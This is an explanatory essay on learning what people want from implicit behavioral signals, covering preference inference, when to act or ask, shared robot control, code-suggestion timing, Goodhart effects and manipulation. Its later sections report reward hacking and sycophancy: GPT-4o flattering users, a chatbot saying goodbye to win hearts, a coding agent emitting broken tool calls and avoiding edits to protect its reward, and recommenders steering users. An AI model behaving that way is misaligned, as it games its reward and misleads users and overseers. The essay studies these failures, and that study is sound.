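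Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation favors the last three, even though they are absurd. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Any such program also determines the person's behavior, so it can't be much shorter than a program for the behavior alone. The third and fourth explanations add only a few lines to that minimum. The second is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses the sign of both the reward and the planner. A realistic account has to be longer because it must describe every human bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

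The argument depends on three premises: the observer's only evidence is behavior, the planner could be anything, and a realistic account of human error is much more complex than the behavior. The researchers support the third with examples but call it a conjecture. The second is the easiest to reject, because nobody seriously believes that people systematically pursue the opposite of what they want.

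Some ambiguity about what people want remains even if they are perfectly rational. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behavior, count it among the main problems in both fields. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes one form of it. If someone received a coin on entering the kitchen and had to return it, with interest, on leaving, her best course of action wouldn't change, so we can't tell from her behavior whether such a payment is part of what she wants. This kind of ambiguity is often harmless, but a machine that mistook a desire for its opposite and acted on the mistake would do the worst possible thing.

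Economists face the same problem when they study shoppers' choices. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) gives an example in which one set of choices fits two populations. In the first, everyone is rational, but half the people would give up a lot of one good for another and half would give up little. In the second, everyone has the same moderate tastes, but half choose irrationally. A policy that suits the first population could be wrong for the second.

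Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether modest assumptions are enough to get around the problem. They simulated agents, some of them shortsighted, overconfident or erratic, moving through small mazes towards rewards. Software then tried to infer the rewards from the agents' movements. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would earn if it pursued the inferred rewards.

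| What the software assumed | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Agents always choose the best action | 67% |
| Agents usually choose better actions, with random errors | 80% |
| Agents are close to optimal, with biases to be learned | 86% |
| Agents have the same biases in mazes where their goals are known | 90% |
| Nothing about how close to optimal they are | 3% |

The version in the last row predicted the agents' movements in new mazes better than the others, but its inferences about their goals were almost worthless. Predicting behavior well therefore doesn't prove that software has learned what someone wants.

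With a fairly weak assumption, the software did much better. But the 90% result required known goals for 7,000 of the 8,000 examples, far more than "some explicit answers" suggests, and the agents were much simpler than people. Shah and colleagues also found that learning the biases worked less well when the agents made no errors. For those agents, an exact model of rational planning earned 98%, while the two learning methods in the table earned 87 to 89%.

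Strong assumptions can still be useful in practice. Rawat and Rust cite a project that inferred travelers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

The theorem also applies to explicit answers to some extent, because answering a question is behavior too. A woman who says she wanted the mug could be mistaken or just polite. A developer who tests a signal against her answer has to assume that people usually know what they want and say so. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and see "no reason for despair", since people judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree.

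## Choosing whether to act, offer help or ask

Even when a signal is well tested, a system still has to decide how to respond to it. In the first section, a long look raised the chance that the woman at the table wants the mug to 0.47. The robot could pass it to her, ask whether she wants it, or do nothing. The best choice depends on both the probability and how bad a mistake would be.

### Comparing the three options

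The standard rule comes from Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), a paper on interfaces in which either the person or the software can start an action. For each option, the software multiplies the value of every outcome by its probability and adds the results, then picks the option with the highest total.

Suppose that passing the mug is worth 10 if she wants it and −20 if she doesn't, a question costs 2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If p is the probability that she wants the mug, the expected values are

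act = 10p − 20(1 − p)

ask = 10p − 2

do nothing = 0

The second line assumes she answers correctly, so the robot passes the mug only if she wants it. At a probability of 0.47, acting is worth −5.9 and asking is worth 2.7, so the robot should ask.

Asking is better than doing nothing when 10p is greater than 2, the loss from asking, so when the probability p is above 0.2. Acting is better than asking when the expected loss from a wrong act, 20(1 − p), is less than 2, so when p is above 0.9. Both thresholds depend on the size of these losses.

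| Situation | Loss from a wrong act | Cost of asking | Ask above | Act above | Best choice at 0.47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the mug | 20 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.90 | Ask |
| An act that cannot be undone | 200 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.99 | Ask |
| An act that is easy to undo | 3 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.33 | Act |
| Questions have become a nuisance | 20 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | Do nothing |

In the last row, the robot asks less often and needs a lower probability to act without asking, because asking to avoid a mistake now carries a larger penalty. If that penalty were above about 6.7, asking would never be the best option, and the robot should act whenever the probability was above 0.67.

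Horvitz points out that the values of acting and doing nothing depend on the person's situation. An unwanted action does more harm when she is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting is higher then. If she is in a hurry, the threshold drops because doing nothing does more harm.

Eric Horvitz applied the rule in LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. It used a message's text to estimate whether the reader wanted to make an appointment, then opened the calendar, asked or waited. If it couldn't identify the day and time, it showed the whole week, a smaller step that was more likely to be right. LookOut also waited longer before offering help with longer messages, because people spent more time on them before they wanted help.

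The rule works well only if its inputs are accurate. If a developer ignores how rarely people want the help, the software will overestimate p and act too often. The values are also hard to measure, and LookOut let users set either the values or the two thresholds.

### Sharing control of a robot arm

A robot that helps someone steer with a joystick can't stop to ask a question at every moment, so it usually gives partial help instead. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, describe the common method, called blending:

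movement = (1 − α) × person's command + α × robot's command

The robot's share, α, is between 0 and 1 and grows with its confidence in the person's goal.

Blending can hide a wrong guess. Suppose the woman steers left towards a glass at full speed (−1), while the robot believes she wants the mug on the right (+1). If α, the robot's share of the blend, is 0.3, the arm moves left at 0.4 of full speed, and she may think the joystick is stiff. If α is 0.6, the arm moves right at 0.2 of full speed even though she is pushing left.

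The system in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) limits α to 0.8 so that the person always has some influence. At 0.8, however, the arm in this example would still move right at 0.6 of full speed. She would have to keep pushing until the robot's estimate changed, which *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) describes as fighting the assistance. *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (2015), on robot arms controlled through a brain-computer interface, addresses this by raising the user's share of control when the two commands differ greatly, so that she can break away.

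The robot's list of possible goals may not include the person's actual goal, as with pushes on the arm. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021), the robot therefore leaves the person more control when even the most likely goal explains her movements poorly.

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) identifies two other drawbacks of blending. Two sensible commands can combine into a bad one, as when the user steers left around a vase, the robot steers right, and the average goes straight into it. Blending also helps little until one goal stands out. In a study where people steered a fork to one of three bites of food, the blending system helped only 31% of the time and took an average of 29 seconds to start. The paper's alternative is to give help that suits all the likely goals, such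 as moving towards the plate. Aronson and Admoni's robot later did this with gaze.

### Speed and the feeling of control

Javdani and colleagues first compared their method with blending in a simpler task, in which ten people used joysticks to pick up objects. The new method was faster and needed less steering, but people felt less in control. One said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". When asked which method they preferred, people leaned towards blending, though with ten people this could be chance.

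The fork study analyzed data from 22 participants and also included an unassisted joystick and a fully automatic robot. Participants felt less in control with each increase in automation. But this time they preferred the new method to blending. The new method turned the fork to the right angle at the start, which was the hardest part, while blending mostly helped after participants had done that themselves.

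The automatic robot was the fastest, but people tended to rank it below the unassisted joystick. That difference could also be due to chance. The robot chose the bite itself, and one participant complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". People may have ranked it low more because they wanted to choose their food than because they wanted to steer. Most GAMMA users also preferred slower buttons that gave them direct control. Fischer-Janzen and colleagues note that people tend to reject highly automated robots that make more mistakes. These findings suggest that people will give up some control for help with something difficult, but not for a little extra speed.

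A robot can preserve people's control by showing them what it has inferred. Belsare and colleagues asked 25 people to put groceries on shelves and sort recycling with a robot arm. The robot inferred goals and blended commands the same way throughout, but it either gave no feedback or reported its guess in one of four ways. A screen showed either a box around the likely target or boxes around all the candidates with their probabilities. Two spoken versions gave similar information.

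With all four kinds of feedback, the robot's guess matched the assigned goal more of the time and changed less often. Showing the probabilities brought no further improvement. About half the participants liked the probability display best for the simple shelving task, but 16% did for the cluttered sorting task, where 48% chose the single box. Trust rose reliably only with the single box in the sorting task, from 4.6 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale.

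The feedback probably worked because people who saw a wrong guess could steer more clearly towards their target. They were then moving the joystick partly to show the robot what they wanted. The participants came from a university campus, and the researchers have yet to test the displays with people who have motor impairments.

When a robot arm shows its guess about what the person wants, she can stop it early, which reduces the loss from a mistake. An easy way to undo the action also reduces the loss, if she notices the error. LookOut's offers were easy to dismiss and disappeared on their own if the user didn't respond. Explicit confirmation makes more sense for an act she can't reverse, such as pouring hot coffee.

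### Following up where a reader struggled

In *From Gaze to Guidance*, Danry, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that watches people read and then asks about the parts that seemed to give them trouble. Participants wore glasses that filmed the scene in front of them and tracked their eyes. Every half second, the language model GPT-4.1 received an image with the gaze point marked and noted the word or object there. When the participant finished the passage, the model searched these notes for signs of difficulty, such as repeated looks at a term. A voice assistant then tentatively raised the likely problem and checked with the reader before explaining anything.

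The 36 people in the analysis each read a passage about inflation and one about plate tectonics. They discussed one passage with the gaze-aware assistant and the other with a version that predicted their difficulties from the text alone.

| Average result | With gaze | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of facts | 96.3% | 88.9% |
| Definitions | 83.3% | 77.8% |
| Understanding of concepts | 51.9% | 49.1% |
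| Participant's rating of the analysis for accuracy (1 to 7) | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Words the participant spoke to the assistant | 57 | 83 |

The improvement in recall was statistically significant but small. With three recall questions per passage, it amounts to 104 correct answers out of 108, up from 96. The differences in definitions and concepts could easily be due to chance. Gaze therefore seems to have helped the assistant find details worth revisiting, but there is no good evidence that it improved deeper understanding.

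The accuracy ratings are also hard to interpret because the gaze-based analysis was more specific. One participant wondered whether its details were random but trusted it because it was so detailed. A study could measure the effect of detail alone by showing people an analysis of someone else's gaze. When participants compared both kinds of analysis for a third passage, 23 of the 36 preferred the gaze-based one. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 13% of the time.

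Several participants said the software had mistaken rereading or skimming for difficulty. One said the passages they had reread "were the parts I understood the best". This ambiguity is a good reason to ask before explaining.

In early trials, the assistant frustrated people by interrupting their reading, even when it had identified a real difficulty, so the researchers moved the conversation to the end of the passage. Waiting can make a question worthwhile. If the penalty for asking is 5 in the middle of a sentence and 2 at the end of the passage, a probability of 0.47 justifies only the later question. However, a reader who misunderstands the first paragraph may struggle with the rest while the assistant waits.

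### When to show a coding suggestion

Coding assistants face the same choice many times an hour. They show suggested code in gray after the cursor, and the programmer presses a key to accept it or keeps typing. A suggestion works much like a question, because it takes time to check and pays off only if the answer is yes. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derived a rule for when it saves time:

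show it if P(accept) > (checking time + waiting time) / (time to write the code by hand − time to edit the suggestion)

If checking a suggestion takes 4 seconds, editing it takes 5, writing the code takes 25 and there is no wait, the threshold is 4 / (25 − 5) = 0.2.

The researchers could not predict checking times well, so they built a model that hides suggestions with a low predicted chance of acceptance. They tested it on records of 168,807 suggestions that GitHub Copilot had shown to 535 programmers at Microsoft. The model could have hidden 25% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected about 95% of those. Since programmers accepted 22.5% of all suggestions in the test data, hiding those would have removed about 6% of the ones they accepted. Hiding 53% of the suggestions would have removed about 20% of the accepted ones.

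The records also leave out what the programmer was doing at the time. In a smaller dataset, 21 programmers later labeled what they had been doing, such as thinking or checking a suggestion. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of predicting whether a programmer would accept a suggestion from 62% to 84%.

Replaying old records can't show how people would respond to fewer suggestions. In *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) tested similar filters on people using JetBrains programming tools. The acceptance rate rose by 33 to 48% across three programming languages. The share of code that came from suggestions fell by 10 to 14%, but the declines were not statistically significant in groups of 62 to 151 users.

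A second JetBrains model decided whether to generate a suggestion at all. In a test with about 3,500 users, it reduced the number generated by 14%, raised the acceptance rate by 2.7% and lowered the share of code that came from suggestions by 2.4%. Filtering saves computing and removes some distractions, but a higher acceptance rate doesn't mean programmers get more help. Neither group measured whether people finished their work sooner.

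Programmers have to rebuild their train of thought after an interruption, as *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) notes. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) studied the timing of larger offers of help. For five days, 15 professional developers used an assistant that offered unprompted advice on code quality. They engaged with 52% of offers made just after a commit, when a developer records a finished piece of work, but dismissed 62% of those made after they had declined an AI edit.

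Just after a developer declined an edit was usually a bad time to offer different help, even though declining might seem to show a need for it. Timing may not explain the whole difference between these offers and those made after a commit, because the offers were also of different kinds. Those made after a commit proposed a review of finished work, while the others followed up on a suggestion the developer had just turned down.

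Typing can give more immediate evidence about when to offer help. The system in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) withholds suggestions when a programmer is typing fast, making many errors or correcting a lot. The one in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) adjusts its delay according to how people respond, and treats a rejection within 0.3 seconds as a blind dismissal. Nobody can evaluate code that quickly, so such a rejection is better evidence of bad timing than of a bad suggestion.

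Predicted acceptance is a poorer guide to which suggestion to show. Mozannar and colleagues took correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut each off at every possible point and had a model pick the version it predicted programmers would be most likely to accept. When the model was also given the first lines of the solution, the version it picked for more than 60 of the problems ended within the first fifth of the remaining code. A short fragment is more likely to be right than a whole function, but it leaves the programmer to write most of the code.

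## Training on a signal without losing its meaning

Predicted acceptance was a good guide to which code suggestions to hide, but when researchers used it to choose where a suggestion should end, it favored short fragments. Other signals can fail in the same way. They predict what people want on past data because nobody had trained the systems that produced those data to raise the signal. Training a system to raise the signal can weaken or break this link. This is often called Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

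### Value and pull

Suppose the signal that an answer gets, such as how long people read it, has two parts:

signal = value + pull

Suppose a signal is the sum of an answer's value and its pull. Value is how much the answer helps, and pull is everything else that raises the signal, such as a bright picture or a cheerful tone. Assume value and pull are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Of two random answers, the one with the higher signal is then also the more valuable one 75% of the time, which would be a very good result for an implicit signal.

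Suppose a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest signal. The signal has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, and the highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen answer has a signal of about 3.5. Value and pull vary equally, so on average each contributes half of that, or 1.77. Choosing by value itself would have given an average value of 2.51. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives the general rule that if ρ is the correlation between signal and value, a share ρ² of the gain in signal is a gain in value. Here ρ is 0.71, so that share is 0.5.

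Selection still helped in this example, and choosing from more answers would help more. It helps less when pull is easier to produce than value. If answers vary twice as much in pull as in value, only a fifth of the gain is value, and the best of 100 answers has a value of 1.12.

Training can do more damage than selection because it can lead a model to give answers it never gave before. Suppose the same amount of training could add either one unit of value, by improving the model's facts, or four units of pull, by making its tone more cheerful. Training that rewards only the signal will make the tone more cheerful. If each unit of pull also reduces value by 0.1 units, perhaps because cheerful answers leave out warnings, the signal rises by 3.6 (4 − 0.4) while value falls by 0.4.

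### When a few outputs score absurdly high

Extreme values are very rare in a normal distribution but much more common in a heavy-tailed one. Suppose one answer in 1,000 coincides with a glitch that raises the signal by a huge and unpredictable amount, regardless of the answer's value. For example, someone might leave a page open overnight, so the log records nine hours of reading. The table shows the average value of the answer with the highest signal.

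| Answers to choose from | Chance of at least one glitch | Value without glitches | Value with glitches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 2.72 | 0.00 |

Testing with 100 answers would reveal little wrong, but with 10,000 answers, the winner almost always has the glitch and is no better than an answer picked at random.

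Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Whether or Where?* that when value has an upper limit and the signal's errors are independent of value, choosing from more outputs keeps helping if the errors are normal. The gains level off if the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has somewhat more extreme values. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the chosen output eventually falls back to the average. When errors are larger for bad outputs than for good ones, selection can do worse than a random choice, even with normal errors. In one simulation, results got worse as the pool grew even though the signal ranked outputs with 83% accuracy, so high accuracy on past data doesn't guarantee that choosing from more outputs will help. Such failures were rare in pools of real model answers, and all of them occurred in code generation.

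*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that selection stays useful when value has a heavier tail than the error, because a very high signal then usually comes from an outstanding output. When the error has the heavier tail, capping the signal is a simple remedy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, note that a bounded reward prevents the extreme form of this failure. Counting no visit as longer than five minutes would remove the advantage of a page left open overnight, but it would not remove ordinary pressures, such as the pressure toward needless length.

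### What an assistant would learn from each signal

The table lists the easiest ways to raise five implicit signals. The entries marked as predictions are based on reasoning about how people behave, not on experiments that trained an assistant on those signals.

| Rewarded signal | Cheap way to raise it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Longer looks | Bright, moving or unfamiliar items, and sentences that people have to reread | Prediction |
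| Longer reading | Long or difficult answers with the main point at the end | Prediction |
| Fewer corrections | Errors that are hard to notice, or doing less | Partly observed in a coding tool; otherwise a prediction |
| Faster acceptance | Short, obvious suggestions | Observed when software selected code suggestions; a prediction for training |
| Later abandonment | Ending every answer with a question, or holding back part of the answer | Prediction |

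Rewarding shorter visits instead of longer ones wouldn't solve the problem of rambling answers, because an assistant would learn to give curt answers to questions that need long ones. Rewarding fewer corrections could make a robot arm timid, because an arm that barely moves gives people little to correct. Chang and colleagues did improve answers by training on mouse data, but they rewarded predicted preferences, not reading time itself, so their result doesn't contradict the prediction about reading time. Systems may also learn to manipulate people to get the signal. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that this happened with simulated users.

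### More browsing without more satisfaction

The most direct comparison of training on ratings and training on actions comes from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. In *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?*, Zhao, Harper and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 1,508 users to six recommenders and analyzed a month of each person's activity. One recommender picked films it predicted the user would rate highly. Another picked films it predicted would draw a positive action, meaning a click for details, an addition to a wishlist or a rating of at least four stars. A third blended the two predictions and adjusted their weights as users responded.

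| Average result | Ratings | Actions | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-page views per user | 9.6 | 13.1 | 14.1 |
| Further pages browsed per user | 41.8 | 72.6 | 48.4 |
| Front-page views with a positive action | 7.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% |
| Front-page views with a negative action | 2.0% | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| Satisfaction | 2.89 | 3.03 | 3.00 |

Users of the action-based recommender browsed 74% more further pages than users of the rating-based one, but they were not significantly more satisfied. They also gave more low ratings and clicked "not interested" more often. Across the experiment, people who browsed more of these pages tended to be less satisfied, perhaps because they were still looking for something to watch. A developer who measured only browsing would have concluded that the action-based recommender was much better.

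The study has two weaknesses as a test of implicit signals. The action signal was partly explicit, since almost half of the positive actions users took during the experiment were high ratings. Only about 60 people per recommender answered each survey question, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference in satisfaction.

The blend kept the extra front-page visits without a significant increase in further browsing, although negative actions remained common. The value-and-pull model suggests why combining signals can help. If a developer averages two signals that reflect the same value but have independent pulls, the pulls partly cancel. The highest-scoring of 100 answers then has a value of 2.05 instead of 1.77. If both signals reward the same thing, such as flattery, averaging them does not help.

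Zhao and colleagues also trained a recommender to make people return within a week. It did not significantly increase return visits. Its satisfaction score of 2.62 was the lowest of the six, though this could be due to chance. People return to a film site for many reasons, so it's hard to tell from a return which recommendations were good.

Twitter's engagement ranking shows a similar gap. The company's tests found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a feed of the latest tweets. But in the audit by Milli and colleagues, users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and its political tweets 0.18 lower. Those political tweets also made users feel worse about their political opponents.

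The researchers then simulated a feed that ranked about 20 tweets per user by the user's survey answers. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. A survey can correct for content people look at but don't want, though not for content they want and might be better off without. When the researchers broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, hostility fell and users didn't see more tweets from their own side. The pool of tweets was small and half of it came from the engagement ranking, so a real feed might behave differently.

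### Surveys as an anchor

Both studies found the gap because the researchers asked people what they thought. Developers can do this throughout training by surveying a random sample of users about each new version and comparing the answers with the signal. In the original value-and-pull model, a gain of 2 units in the signal should bring 1 unit of value. If the surveys show a gain of only 0.2 units, most of the signal's gain is pull, and the developer should stop training on that signal or change the reward.

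A developer needs about 3,700 answers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of satisfied users from 70% to 67%. With 60 answers for each, the developer would have that chance only if the share fell by more than 20 percentage points.

Checking the outputs with the highest signal also helps, because selection and training favor them. Gui and colleagues use a sample of outputs of known quality to check whether the highest-scoring ones are better than average. If those outputs are worse, they limit how many outputs the system may choose from. They set the limit on one half of the data and test it on the other. A developer could do the same with reading time by surveying more of the users whose visits were unusually long.

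### Hearts that favored goodbyes

Before training on hearts, Han and colleagues had good reasons to trust them. Users of Meta's chatbot who gave hearts to a larger share of messages on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. The reward model's predictions also had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often users gave hearts across ten versions of the chatbot, but nobody had trained those versions to earn hearts.

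The researchers then trained three versions that differed only in the weight on the heart reward. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. They randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
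| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version with the highest weight sometimes replied to unclear messages by repeatedly saying goodbye.

The goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts. Even if each goodbye doubled the chance of a heart, the extra 2.1 percentage points of messages containing "bye" would raise the heart rate by only about 2%, far less than 28%. Han and colleagues attribute most of the change to a more positive tone. Some users may have valued that tone, particularly in conversations about relationships and companionship, where hearts increased most. But the live test measured hearts, so it can't show how much of the increase reflects value to users.

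Stopping at a lower weight would have avoided some of the damage. For each 1% lost in helpfulness, the first increase, to a weight of 0.1, gained about 2.4% in hearts, while the increase from 0.1 to 0.3 gained only about 1.5%. The researchers found that trying several weights limited the problem effectively in practice. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer scores high on helpfulness. A goodbye would then earn a reward where it suits the conversation, but not in reply to a greeting.

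### Limits on drift

Meta's training also penalized drift from the starting model, which developers usually measure with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

The average is over the trained model's outputs. Limiting drift keeps those outputs close to the kinds of answers on which the signal was accurate. Kwa and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which performance on the true goal began to fall once a model had drifted too far.

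A limit on drift works much less well if the signal has heavy tails. In the original value-and-pull model, raising the average signal by 10 through an overall shift takes a drift of 25. Now suppose the starting model produces a glitched answer once in a million answers, and that answer has a signal of 1,000. If the trained model produces it 1% of the time, the average signal also rises by about 10, but the drift is only 0.08 and the other 99% of answers are no better than before.

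Kwa and colleagues proved that heavy-tailed errors in the reward let a model earn arbitrarily high reward with very little drift and no gain in value. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of value, loosening the limit on drift lets value keep rising. The two reward models they examined mostly appeared to have light tails, but they doubt that errors are independent in practice. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that picking the best of a limited number of outputs avoids the most severe form of this failure for a class of heavy-tailed rewards.

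### When the check has the same fault as the training

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, we can't tell from this case how much the ratings contributed.

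Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users. Such trials measure thumbs ratings, choices between answers and how much people use the product. The results looked good, and although some expert testers felt something was slightly off, the company went ahead. A trial that relies on users' immediate approval can't reliably detect when a model has been trained too far toward winning it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and has since promised to add one, and to block releases over qualitative concerns even when the metrics are good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The MovieLens attempt to train on return visits suggests this will be difficult.

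Hearts and thumbs are explicit feedback, so these two cases are only indirect evidence about gaze, reading time or abandonment. The same basic problem applies to implicit signals, because training rewards whatever raises a signal, whether or not the user meant it as a rating. The particular side effects would differ, since training on reading time would not reward a model for saying goodbye early and might teach it to prolong conversations. Implicit signals may well be easier to raise without adding value, because a long visit has more possible causes than a thumbs-up.

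### Coding tools trained on what users do

Cursor trains its coding assistant, Composer, on implicit signals. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. In a randomized test, the assistant's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These measures are probably close to what the training rewarded, so they are weak evidence that users got more value.

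The team also found two unwanted strategies. Composer reads files and runs commands through instructions called tool calls. The developers had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by producing broken ones on tasks it was likely to fail. Counting those examples as failures fixed this. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it didn't write could not lower its reward. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until the developers noticed and changed the reward. This drop is the best evidence for the prediction that rewarding fewer corrections teaches a system to do less.

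Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that each such strategy works like a bug report. Their argument is reasonable for faults that users notice or that change a simple count, as both of these did. Relying on real users gives less protection against code that looks fine but fails months later.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes training in which another language model judged each suggested edit. The Copilot team used developers' behavior mainly to test the result, including how many suggestions they accepted or dismissed and how many accepted characters they kept after 30 seconds and after five minutes. In one test, developers accepted fewer suggestions and kept fewer characters when a new model was used without the separate code-completion model, so the team added training to fix this.

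Using several measures helps because each can mislead. Showing more suggestions may raise the number accepted but also interrupt people more. Interface changes can affect the measures too. When the software stopped repeating suggestions that people had ignored, dismissals fell by 22% with no change to the model. A developer who looked only at dismissals might have thought the model had improved.

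A signal kept for measurement can still lose its meaning if developers use it to choose among many versions. In the original value-and-pull model, the highest-scoring of 20 versions would have a signal of about 2.6, half of it pull. The Copilot team compared many versions without adjusting its significance tests for the number of candidates, so some apparent improvements may be chance. Retesting the chosen version on new users would correct for luck, but any lasting pull would inflate the signal again. Developers would need a survey or a different signal to detect that pull.

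## Preventing an assistant from steering the behavior it learns from

Surveys can show that a signal has lost its meaning, but only if the system hasn't also changed the people who answer them. A system can raise a signal by choosing outputs that score well with people as they are, as in the value-and-pull examples, or by changing people so that they give the signal more readily.

Suppose a news app earns a reward for every minute a woman reads. She spends three minutes on each gardening story and one minute on each alarming one, but after 20 alarming stories she becomes anxious and spends five minutes on each new one. Ten gardening stories would bring 30 minutes of reading, and ten alarming stories only 10. A hundred gardening stories would bring 300 minutes, and a hundred alarming stories 420 (20 × 1 + 80 × 5). An app that maximizes her reading time over more than 40 stories would therefore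 make her anxious. If a survey then asked whether she wanted more alarming stories, she might well say yes.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* proves a general version of this. Suppose a system can permanently switch a person from one set of preferences to another, and the new set brings a higher average reward than anything possible under the old one. If the system maximizes her reactions over a long enough period, switching her preferences is always the better strategy.

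An app doesn't have to plan ahead to steer its users' behavior. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) notes that a company can push a recommender towards long-term manipulation by repeatedly retraining and adjusting it, even if each round of training rewards only immediate reactions. Live tests can have the same effect. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on chatbot characters used by the public, describes tests that judged each new model mainly by how much it increased engagement. Engagement could rise because people enjoyed the new model more, or because it made them more dependent.

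### When influence counts as manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues identify four features that definitions of manipulation draw on:

- Incentive: changing the person increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- Intent: the system behaves as if it were planning the change in order to reach some goal.
- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
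- Harm: she ends up worse off than if the system had not acted.

There is no agreement on which conditions are necessary for an assistant to count as steering the behavior it learns from. An incentive alone is not enough, because the system may never discover the behavior that would be rewarded. Intent here doesn't require a mind, and one test for it is to change how people respond. If an assistant drops flattery once flattery stops earning approval and switches to something else that works, its behavior looks planned rather than accidental.

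Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert, because they see influence that a person knows about as persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she doesn't. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objects that guilt trips are manipulative even when they are obvious. That seems right, so covertness is better treated as a warning sign than as a requirement. Harm is even harder to judge, because people disagree about which changes in someone's beliefs or tastes are bad for her.

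Three cases show how the criteria come apart.

| Case | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tutor reorders exercises to hold a student's attention | Yes | Yes, if it adapts to her | Low, if she asked for this | Unlikely, if she learns more |
| An interface makes corrections tiresome | Yes, if fewer corrections count as success | Possibly none | Partial: she notices the nuisance but not its purpose | Errors stay in her work |
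| An assistant learns which tone ends a user's hesitation | Yes, if acceptance earns a reward | Yes, if it changes tone when one stops working | High | Depends on why she hesitated |

A tutor's influence on students is the easiest to defend. Carroll and colleagues point out that software that orders mathematics exercises is supposed to change what students believe, and would be useless if it didn't. But if the software is rewarded for attention rather than learning, it could hold students' attention with easy exercises, which their consent to being taught wouldn't cover.

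The interface could do harm that no one planned. A company might test ten layouts and keep the one with the fewest corrections, without noticing that this layout hides the button for reporting errors. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intent to an AI system based on its designers' aims or on effects they could have foreseen. On that view, the company would be responsible once it had reason to suspect that the hidden button explained the drop in corrections.

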